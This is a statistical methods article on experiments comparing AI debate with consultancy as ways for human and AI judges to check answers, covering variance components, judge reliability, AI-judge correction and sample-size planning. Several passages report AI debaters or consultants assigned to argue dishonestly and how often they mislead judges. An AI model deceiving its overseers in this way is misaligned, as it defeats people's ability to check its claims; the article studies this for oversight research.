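The analysis used logistic mixed models with a random effect for each participant. In consultancy, the odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10). In debate, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). A third model, which tested whether these ratios differ, estimated that the debate ratio was 1.55 times the consultancy ratio (0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). None of the three results is statistically significant. They are compatible both with debate removing a real disadvantage for mainstream judges and with beliefs making no difference under either protocol.

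The 10.5-point gap between 15.2 and 4.7 is a difference between two differences, so the estimate is imprecise despite the nearly 900 sessions. Its standard error would be about 6 points even if all the sessions were independent.

The estimates are less reliable than their intervals suggest, for two reasons. First, the models have no term for the claim, although each of the 121 claims was used in about seven of the 896 sessions. Second, the two protocols used different sets of judges. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of them for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better or more practised judges. Accuracy before any arguments was similar in the debate and consultancy sessions (63.2% and 61.4%), which is some evidence against a large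 selection effect, but equally well-informed judges may still differ in how well they weigh arguments.

Judges also differ in traits other than belief. Two sceptics can differ as much in patience or reading skill as a sceptic and a mainstream judge do, and the judge component includes those differences too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise groups judges by initial belief, so the variation within each group remains to be measured.

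### Questions

Michael and colleagues looked for question effects by comparing the variance within questions to the overall variance. If some questions are much harder than others, two verdicts on the same question should agree more often than two verdicts on different questions, so the variance within questions should be lower. In human debates, the average variance within questions was 0.15 and the overall variance was 0.13. They concluded there was no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determined the outcome.

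This test had little chance of finding an effect. The human debates averaged only 1.45 per question, so they covered about 107 questions, of which at most 48 had a second debate. If question difficulty had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, which would make it a major source of variation, we would expect the two verdicts to disagree on about 10 of the 48 questions. If all questions were equally difficult, we would expect 13 disagreements. These counts vary by about 3 either way by chance, so the test could not distinguish the two cases.

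The design also tied questions to debaters. Two or three participants read each story and then argued all the debates about it, to save reading time. A low success rate on a story could therefore have come from hard questions or weak debaters.

Other evidence from the same experiment suggests that questions do matter. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even a perfect judge would have agreed with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Since judges were wrong in 16% of human debates, nearly half of their errors could come from faulty questions.

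Khan and colleagues had about 20 verdicts on each question, half of them on debates. Accuracy varied less across questions in debate than in consultancy, as it did across judges, but the difference was smaller. They did not estimate a variance component, but their voting experiments give a rough idea of its size. They pooled verdicts on the same question from different judges, each of whom had read a separately generated transcript. With six votes weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

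If the same 12% of questions had misled every judge, voting would not have helped. If errors had been independent, a majority of six would have been right 98.6% of the time (counting ties as half). The result is much closer to the second case, so most errors must have come from a particular judge or a particular transcript. Khan and colleagues note that they can't tell which. The questions had passed a strict filter for clarity, so a less selective set would probably show larger question effects.

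Voting helped much less when the judge and the transcript stayed the same. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, at a temperature high enough to vary its verdicts, and took the majority. Accuracy rose 4 points, from about 79% to 83%. Three votes with independent errors would have raised it to 89%. Most of this judge's errors therefore recurred when it judged the same debate again, so extra verdicts of this kind are a poor substitute for new transcripts or new judges.

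### Debaters

The first attempt to measure the effect of debaters' skill compared human debaters with GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues interpret this as evidence that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled.

The pattern is what supporters of debate hope for, but the evidence is weak. The two changes differ by 12 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 even if all sessions were independent. The 2023 version of GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than general skill. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent.

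GPT-4 was an especially poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% of the time when it was an honest one, though with about 38 sessions of each kind, that difference could be chance. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Two years later, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges were right 84% of the time with an honest GPT-4o consultant and only 37% of the time with a dishonest one. The judges and questions had changed along with the model, so these results don't by themselves show that AI models had learned to deceive. GPT-4 had to defend wrong answers about a story that the judge could ask it to quote, whereas GPT-4o could cite real misinformation from the internet.

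Training a debater while keeping the judge and the type of question the same gives a cleaner comparison. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained Llama 3 8B on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The model then debated copies of itself, and training reinforced the speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

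Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. They also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so for these debaters, most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides and little came from rebuttal.

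The four-point gain is small compared with the 12-point gap between human and AI judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. It is also a net figure, because the trained model argued both sides. The same judge supplied both the training signal and the final verdicts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to another judge.

Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters on human judges, who were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. AI judges had rated GPT-4-Turbo only 62 Elo points above Claude 2.1 and placed GPT-3.5 another 139 points lower, yet human accuracy was nearly the same with the two weaker models. Khan and colleagues suggest that people and AI models find different things persuasive, which would be an interaction between judge and debater. However, the weaker models debated a different set of 32 questions, so differences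 in question difficulty may explain part of their gap with GPT-4-Turbo.

Debaters matter most when they are unequal. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran a tournament to rank eleven AI models by debating skill. The models debated 50 exam questions, and GPT-4o judged. One side defended the official answer, and the other proposed and defended an alternative. Every pair debated every question twice, swapping sides.

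Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of its debates when it defended the official answer against the much stronger DeepSeek V3. When the two models swapped sides on the same 50 questions, DeepSeek won 88%. The official answer won four times as often when the stronger model defended it.

### Seven judges, four debaters

Cao and Zhao also repeated a smaller tournament with seven different AI judges. Four models debated one another on both sides of the questions. Each judge decided 600 debates, and each debater took part in 300 of them. The table shows how often each debater won.

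| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 70% | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 64% | 38% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67% | 63% | 42% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test questions | 56% | 56% | 49% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

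Six of the seven judges ranked the debaters in the same order. Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is robust to the choice of judge, provided the judge can follow instructions. That conclusion is reasonable for the order, although one of the six put Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o mini by only two wins out of 300.

The choice of judge still matters. The best and worst debaters were 57 points apart with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but only 13 points apart with the original Llama 3.1 8B. Applying the mean-square method to the first six rows gives a standard deviation of about 16 points for debaters and 8 points for the interaction between debater and judge, including noise. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 3 points, and removing it leaves more than 7 points for the interaction, because noise adds to the variance, not to the standard deviation directly. Two experiments that compare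 the same debaters with different judges from this group could easily find gaps that differ by a factor of two.

Khan and colleagues had three AI judges score the same matches and also found that more capable judges generally separated strong debaters from weak ones more sharply. In one matchup, a GPT-3.5 debater beat a GPT-4-Turbo debater 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged and 30% when GPT-3.5 judged.

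The tournament cannot show how much judges differ in *accuracy*. Every debate has one winner, so the four debaters' win rates average 50% whoever is judging, and the judge component is always zero. Mistral 7B, in the last row, usually failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the win to the side defending the official answer. Each debater was on that side half the time, so each won half its debates. Mistral 7B would have looked almost perfect if judges had been measured by accuracy, even though it could hardly do the task. Debates still undecided after five rounds also went to the official answer. A debate experiment that measures accuracy should count unusable verdicts separately or score them as 50%.

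### Components that remain unmeasured

No published debate experiment appears to have estimated separate variance components for debaters, judges and questions. At least two collected verdicts in roughly the layout needed to do so. Khan and colleagues had 20 AI debaters argue against copies of themselves on 400 questions, and three AI judges scored the debates. Cao and Zhao had each of seven judges assess every pairing of four debaters. Both teams published averages for each judge and debater, which don't show how results varied from question to question. Elasky and colleagues changed the debater and the judge together, which confounds the two effects.

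Nobody has reported whether debate helps on the same questions whoever is judging, or whether some debaters are better on particular kinds of question. Either interaction would affect how many questions an experiment needs.

The largest gap in the evidence on human judges is how much their verdicts depend on the transcript. Michael and colleagues' judges took part in the debates as they happened, and Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every verdict, so no two people in either experiment judged the same transcript. A judge who did badly may have been careless or may have read worse debates. If most of the variation comes from transcripts, researchers can address it by generating more debates per question, but if it comes from judges, they need to recruit more of them, which usually costs far more.

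Some of this could come from existing data. Michael and colleagues released their dataset, so anyone could refit their model with terms for the question and the debaters. However, so few questions had a second debate that the question component would remain very uncertain. The individual verdicts from Khan and colleagues' AI experiments would be more informative, because the same questions recur with every debater and judge. Those verdicts only cover models from 2023, but they would at least show which interactions are large enough to plan for.

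## Checking the reliability of judge verdicts

Suppose Ben reads a debate on question 61 and picks the wrong answer. He might pick the right one if he judged the same transcript again, which would mean his verdicts are inconsistent. Ada might have judged that transcript correctly, which would mean the verdict depends on the judge. Or the honest debater might have missed the decisive quotation, and a second debate on the question would have led both judges to the right answer.

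The same variance components apply to all three cases. Suppose one AI model plays every debater and judges are right in 78% of debates, so the variance of a single verdict is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172. Suppose 0.040 of this comes from questions (Q), 0.010 from judges (J), 0.015 from judges' strengths on particular questions (QJ), 0.035 from transcripts (T), 0.020 from judges' reactions to particular transcripts (JT), and 0.052 from inconsistency on the same transcript (E). The correlation between two verdicts on a question, called an intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that comes from the sources they have in common.

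| Second verdict | Sources in common | Correlation | Verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same transcript | Q, J, QJ, T, JT | 0.70 | 90% |
| Another judge, same transcript | Q, T | 0.44 | 81% |
| Same judge, new transcript | Q, J, QJ | 0.38 | 79% |
| Another judge, new transcript | Q | 0.23 | 74% |

For comparison, two verdicts from different judges on unrelated questions would both be right or both be wrong 66% of the time. An experimenter who checked only the first row would find that 90% of verdicts repeat, but a team that reran the experiment with its own judges and debates would match only 74% of them.

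### Would the same judge repeat the verdict?

The simplest measure is how often repeated verdicts match. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose between the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The inconsistency was concentrated in a few tasks. The median rate per task was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and randomised their order, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

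For scores or probabilities, the intraclass correlation is more informative because it accounts for how far apart two scores are. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The correlation was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. The second figure follows from the first, because if single scores have a correlation of r, the average of k scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging reduces only the random part of the judge's error, so a misunderstanding that affects all five scores remains.

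Repeating an identical prompt also does not show how the prompt's wording affects the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, therefore recommends varying the wording even for a judge that always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt. When Zhu simulated such a judge with three wordings, reliability across wordings averaged 0.87, but individual studies mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

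### Would another judge agree?

Two judges who guess will agree on half of all two-answer questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Yagubyan's two judges agreed 76% of the time. Chance agreement was about 51%, so kappa was (0.76 − 0.51) / 0.49, or 0.51.

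The kappa between two judges depends on whether the analyst records which answer each judge chose or whether each judge was right. Suppose Ada and Ben are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of debates, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If the analyst records the chosen answers, and the correct answer appears first half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If the analyst records correctness, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0. The first kappa shows that both judges respond to something in the debates, and the second shows that they share mistakes no more often than chance predicts. Readers can't interpret a kappa unless the report says which of the two was recorded.

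### Would a new transcript lead to the same verdict?

With an AI judge, experimenters can collect repeated verdicts on several transcripts of the same question, as described earlier. People cannot judge the same question twice independently, but pairs of human judges provide the same information. Two judges share Q and T if they read the same transcript, but only Q if they read different transcripts on the same question. In the example above, the covariances are 0.075 and 0.040, respectively, so the transcript component is the difference, 0.035. Its square root is 0.19, which means that a typical judge's chance of being right has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between debates on the same question. In consultancy, this calculation works only if the consultant defends the same answer in both transcripts.

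Research on AI judges in other settings is little help in estimating this component. Messing found that repeated verdicts mattered much less than the choice of judge, but those judges labelled fixed texts, whereas a debater may find the decisive quotation in one debate and miss it in the next.

### The generalizability coefficient and what it ranks

The measures so far concern single verdicts, but experimenters usually draw conclusions from averages. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the things measured, so it has no meaning until the analyst says what those things are. There are two versions:

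- **Relative decisions** compare things with one another, such as which of several debaters is best. The coefficient is σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + relative error), where relative error includes only effects that can change the ranking.
- **Absolute decisions** compare each thing with a fixed standard, such as 80% accuracy. The denominator then also includes effects that raise or lower every score together. This version is often called the index of dependability, or Φ.

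Suppose a company wants to rank AI models by how often judges are right when each model plays both debaters. The same four judges assess every model on the same 100 questions, with one debate per model and question. The variance between debaters is 0.004.

| Source of error | Component | Number averaged | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater and question | 0.020 | 100 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
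| Debater and judge | 0.002 | 4 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |
| Remaining noise | 0.100 | 400 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Question | 0.030 | 100 | – | 0.00030 |
| Judge | 0.006 | 4 | – | 0.00150 |
| Question and judge | 0.010 | 400 | – | 0.00003 |
| Total | | | 0.00095 | 0.00278 |

The reliability coefficient is 0.004 / 0.00495, or 0.81, for ranking the models, and 0.004 / 0.00678, or 0.59, for deciding whether a model meets the 80% standard. Four unusually good judges would raise every model's accuracy, which would not change the ranking but could lift a weak model to 80%.

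The same calculation with questions as the object answers something else. In the earlier table of probabilities from Ada, Ben and Cara, the components were 0.031 for questions, 0.008 for judges and 0.007 for the residual. A single judge's scores therefore have a coefficient of 0.82 for ranking the four debates by how clearly the right side won, and 0.67 for absolute decisions. Neither figure shows whether these judges could tell two debaters apart. Anand found that differences between AI systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores on two benchmarks. Scores like these can be reliable about which questions are hard and unreliable about which system is better. (With a single judge, the coefficient also has an upper limit that no number of questions can raise.)

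Because debate and consultancy are fixed protocols, the useful figure for comparing them is the standard error of their difference, not the coefficient.

A coefficient can also be low because there are few differences to detect. If every debater were equally good, the debater component would be zero and so would the coefficient, even with excellent judges. Zhu demonstrated the problem with 210 short answers to science questions, each built to contain some of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu knew which points each answer contained and so had a perfect answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for right-or-wrong items, was 0.5223 for the AI judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key itself, so a perfect judge would have scored about the same as the AI judge.

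In simulations with a judge that was wrong 4.72% of the time, Zhu raised the reliability coefficient KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. Experimenters should therefore report the variance between debaters alongside any reliability coefficient, and should not compare coefficients from experiments with different debaters.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Judges can be consistent without being accurate. Two judges who always pick the first answer will agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier verdicts, but each will be right only half the time. Zhu reports a milder example of this problem from a pilot study, in which the AI judge gave each of 20 answers the same score in two runs. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, and it would have been the same however inaccurate the scores were.

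Separate rates for each type of error are more informative. Zhu's judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the points they contained, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the answer. The equivalent in consultancy is to report accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether AI judges notice changes that matter. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after edits. Some edits altered only the formatting, tone or word order, while others made the claim broader or more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people independently decided which edits really made a claim go further. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9%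 of those that should have. They noticed broader claims more often than more confident ones. Extending a claim to a neighbouring field changed 45% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21%.

Some of this insensitivity may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues converted judges' graded scores to verdicts with a cut-off, so a judge who lowered a score without crossing the cut-off counted as not having noticed. The result is still worrying for debate, because a dishonest debater can quote a story accurately and then overstate what the quotation proves. Software that verifies quotations cannot catch this. An opponent in a debate might point out the exaggeration, but in consultancy there is no opponent to do so.

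Debate experimenters could run a similar check on their own judges by rewording some transcripts without changing the arguments, and in others replacing the decisive quotation with one that supports the other answer. A good judge should keep the verdict in the first case and change it in the second. Both tests are necessary because a judge who never changes a verdict would pass the first.

Agreement among several AI judges has the same weakness. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

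| What the raters scored | AI with AI | Human with human | AI with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two measures, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they seemed to be judging something different. Adding more AI judges moved their average closer to the view they shared, but no closer to the human scores. The gap between AI and human judges was much smaller for task quality, the only measure with checkable requirements. Debate experiments also use questions with checkable answers, so agreement among their judges may be a better sign of accuracy than it would be on the open-ended questions that debate is ultimately meant for.

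### How much five judges are worth

If errors are independent, voting is very effective. When five judges are each right 75% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

AI judges' errors are rarely independent. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of r, the average of their verdicts is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges give the precision of about 1.7 independent judges.

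This number measures the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose that in half of the debates all five judges give the same verdict because they respond to the same decisive argument, and in the other half they judge independently. The correlation between their verdicts is then 0.5, and the majority is right 82% of the time. If each debate instead has its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution that gives the same average accuracy and correlation, the majority is right only 77% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give the same warning about their own estimates in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

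In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth only 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct and people disagreed about many of the sentences. However, adjusting for that disagreement explained only 7–14% of the shortfall.

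More capable judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on small open-weight models, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This panel was still much more accurate than the ten small models. Its majority was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than that of an 11-judge panel that mixed strong and weak models and was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Choosing a panel by its effective number of judges alone is therefore a mistake.

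Evidence conflicts on whether using judges from different model families makes a panel more reliable. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges' errors were about as correlated between companies as within the same company. Researchers with an answer key can measure the correlation for their own panel.

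In debate, experimenters can reduce the correlation between judges by giving each one a different transcript. With the components at the start of this section, the correlation is 0.44 when judges read the same transcript and 0.23 when they read different ones. Five judges then provide as much information as 2.6 independent judges, instead of 1.8. This may partly explain why voting worked so well in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where every human judge read a separate debate.

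### When AI judges stand in for people

Human verdicts are expensive, so experimenters may collect AI verdicts on every transcript and human verdicts on only a few. They can use the answer key to measure how often the AI judge is right, but not how often people would have been right about the same transcripts. This matters because human and AI judges can respond differently to a protocol, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

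Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for AI judges that mark answers as right or wrong. It needs two rates, estimated from cases that both people and the AI have judged. Applied to debate, *sensitivity* is how often the AI judge is right when the human judge is right, and *specificity* is how often the AI judge is wrong when the human judge is wrong. The estimated human accuracy is

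(AI accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The rates must come from the same protocol as the verdicts. Suppose people are right in 85% of debates and 75% of consultancies, and the AI judge behaves as follows.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | |
| Specificity | 60% | 80% | |
| AI accuracy | 82.5% | 57.5% | 25 points |
| Corrected, separate rates | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
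| Corrected, pooled rates | 104% | 56% | 47 points |

For the last row, the experimenters pooled equal numbers of debates and consultancies to calculate one sensitivity (81%) and one specificity (72.5%). The result is worse than no correction and includes an impossible accuracy of 104%. Using the same rates for both protocols divides the AI judge's difference between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so if the AI exaggerates the benefit of debate, a pooled correction will exaggerate it further.

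Error rates are likely to differ, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in consultancy occur because the consultant obscures the evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that judges become less accurate with stronger consultants, so the rates need to be measured again when the debater model changes.

Even with separate rates, the correction can be imprecise. Suppose the AI judge has judged 1,000 debates and people have judged a random 100 of them. With the table's figures for debate, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the 100 human verdicts alone, so the experimenters would do better to ignore the AI judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human verdicts alone, which requires an AI judge with high sensitivity and specificity.

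*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human verdicts more efficiently. It starts with the average AI verdict on all the debates and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts on the debates both judged. A later version also gives the AI verdicts less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. In the same example, its standard error would be about 3.2 points, equivalent to 125 human verdicts instead of 100. All of these standard errors assume that the human verdicts are independent, so they will be too small if a few people supply most of them.

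The gain from adding AI verdicts to human ones depends on the squared correlation between them, which is only 0.22 here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a value of at least 0.4 and advises against using an AI judge below 0.2. The sample-size formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows why. To match the precision of 200 human verdicts, a researcher needs only 65 if the squared correlation is 0.7 and the AI has judged 2,000 cases. At 0.22, the researcher would need 156 even with unlimited AI verdicts.

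A disadvantage of prediction-powered inference is that people must have judged a random sample. If the experimenters in the example had instead chosen equal numbers of debates that people got right and wrong, the AI judge would have looked 15 points too accurate, and the method would have put human accuracy at about 67% instead of 85%. Lee and colleagues' correction would still give 85%, because the balance between right and wrong verdicts does not affect sensitivity or specificity. But their correction would also fail if the chosen debates were unusually easy for the AI judge, since that would change those rates.

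Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. When a test compares conditions on the same items, people must judge the same random sample of those items in every condition. In a debate experiment, they would judge the same questions under both protocols, with different people judging each version. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts per condition, and the package returns no results with fewer than 15.

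The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false positives from uncorrected AI scores were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong verdicts, higher agreement reduced false positives, but the false-positive rate could still reach about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

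A bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo constructed an example in which new instructions improved an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The AI judge preferred longer text, and its scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, although their intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.83. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human scores per condition gave an estimate of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The correlation was high because the judge ranked most feedback well, but a high overall correlation does not show whether the judge's errors favour one condition.

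*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace people altogether. Each item needs at least three human verdicts, but the same people don't have to judge every item. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the AI's, and compares agreement within the two panels. The AI passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed panel must be reliably above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough. Human agreement should be at least 0.2, since otherwise there is too little agreement for the AI to preserve. Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge.

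For debate, this would require about 300 human verdicts per protocol, with three people reading each transcript. Experimenters need a separate test for each protocol, because an AI judge might resemble people in debate but not in consultancy. They should also check the AI judge's verdicts against the answer key. If a dishonest consultant fools most people, an AI judge fooled by the same arguments will pass the test, while one that sees through them may fail.

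## Choosing the number of judges, questions and debaters

On a fixed budget, using more judges means using fewer questions. A *design projection* (called a D-study in generalizability theory) uses estimated variance components to calculate the error that a planned design would have, so experimenters can compare dozens of designs before paying for any of them.

### The error in a protocol difference

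Suppose every judge judges every question with every debater, once in debate and once in consultancy. Each debater is an AI model that plays both sides. As shown earlier, subtracting one protocol's average from the other's then cancels the effects of judges' general skill, questions and debaters, as well as the interactions between any two of these.

The interactions with protocol remain. Ada's special aptitude for debate raises only the debate average. With *j* judges, each protocol's average includes the mean of *j* such effects, which has a variance of σ²(PJ) / *j*. The variance of a difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances, so judges contribute 2σ²(PJ) / *j*. The same reasoning applies to questions and debaters, which gives

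variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(PQ) / *q* + σ²(PJ) / *j* + σ²(PD) / *d* + σ²(R) / *N*].

*q*, *j* and *d* are the numbers of questions, judges and debaters. R is the residual, which contains noise and the interactions among three or more factors. *N* is the number of verdicts per protocol, which is *q* × *j* × *d* in a fully crossed design. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

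The formula treats Ada's aptitude for debate and her aptitude for consultancy as two separate draws, each with variance σ²(PJ), so judges' gains from debate have a variance of 2σ²(PJ). Software reports a variance that differs from σ²(PJ) and depends on how the analyst coded the protocols. To get σ²(PJ) for the formula, the analyst must double the reported variance if the protocols were coded +1 and −1, as in Judd and colleagues, or halve it if they were coded 0 and 1.

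This example uses invented variance components: 0.010 for protocol and question, 0.002 for protocol and judge, 0.003 for protocol and debater, and 0.12 for the residual. The benefit of debate then has a standard deviation of 14 points across questions, 6 across judges and 8 across debaters. The calculation below assumes 100 questions, five judges and four debaters.

| Source | Component | Divided by | Result |
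|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and question | 0.010 | 100 | 0.00010 |
| Protocol and judge | 0.002 | 5 | 0.00040 |
| Protocol and debater | 0.003 | 4 | 0.00075 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 2,000 | 0.00006 |
| Total | | | 0.00131 |

Doubling the total gives a variance of 0.00262, so the standard error is 5.1 percentage points. The benefit of debate varies most from question to question, but questions account for only 8% of the error because there are 100 of them. The four debaters account for 57%.

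Multiplying the number of questions by ten would increase the verdicts per protocol from 2,000 to 20,000 but reduce the standard error only to 4.8 points. Doubling the judges and debaters instead would reduce it to 3.7 points. If the claim covers only these five judges and four debaters, their interactions with protocol are part of what the experiment is measuring, so the two interaction terms drop out and the standard error is 1.8 points with the original 2,000 verdicts.

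Doubling the judges and debaters also quadruples the number of verdicts, but only if the design stays fully crossed. The experimenters could instead spread the original 2,000 verdicts evenly over ten judges and eight debaters, so that each question is used with only 20 of the 80 judge-debater combinations. The standard error would be 3.8 points, almost as small as with 8,000 verdicts. Both protocols must use the same 2,000 combinations of question, judge and debater, because otherwise the interactions between them will not cancel.

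The formula slightly understates the standard error because it makes two simplifications. First, it divides the whole residual by the number of verdicts, but a transcript's flaws affect all five judges who read it. If 0.035 of the residual comes from transcripts, that part should be divided by the 400 transcripts, not the 2,000 verdicts, which raises the standard error from 5.1 to 5.3 points, or from 1.8 to 2.1 with fixed judges and debaters. Second, the residual may contain an interaction between protocol, judge and debater, which more questions would not reduce.

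The formula applies only if every judge works under both protocols. If debate and consultancy each had their own five judges, differences in the judges' general skill would no longer cancel. With a judge variance component of 0.010, the standard error would rise from 5.1 to 8.1 points, even though the experiment would have twice as many judges.

### From standard error to minimum detectable difference

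A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly that large, the estimate will fall below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

The multiplier is larger with few judges or debaters, because the experimenters also have to estimate the standard error from the data. Judd and colleagues allow for this by using a *t* distribution with an approximate number of degrees of freedom. The first design in the table has about six degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.3.

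| Design | Standard error | 2.8 standard errors | With the *t* correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 5 judges, 4 debaters | 5.1 | 14.3 | 17 |
| 1,000 questions, 5 judges, 4 debaters | 4.8 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 100 questions, 10 judges, 8 debaters | 3.7 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 100 questions, 5 judges, 4 debaters, judges and debaters fixed | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

All figures are in percentage points. An experimenter who expects debate to beat consultancy by 10 points should not use either of the first two designs to support a claim about new judges and debaters.

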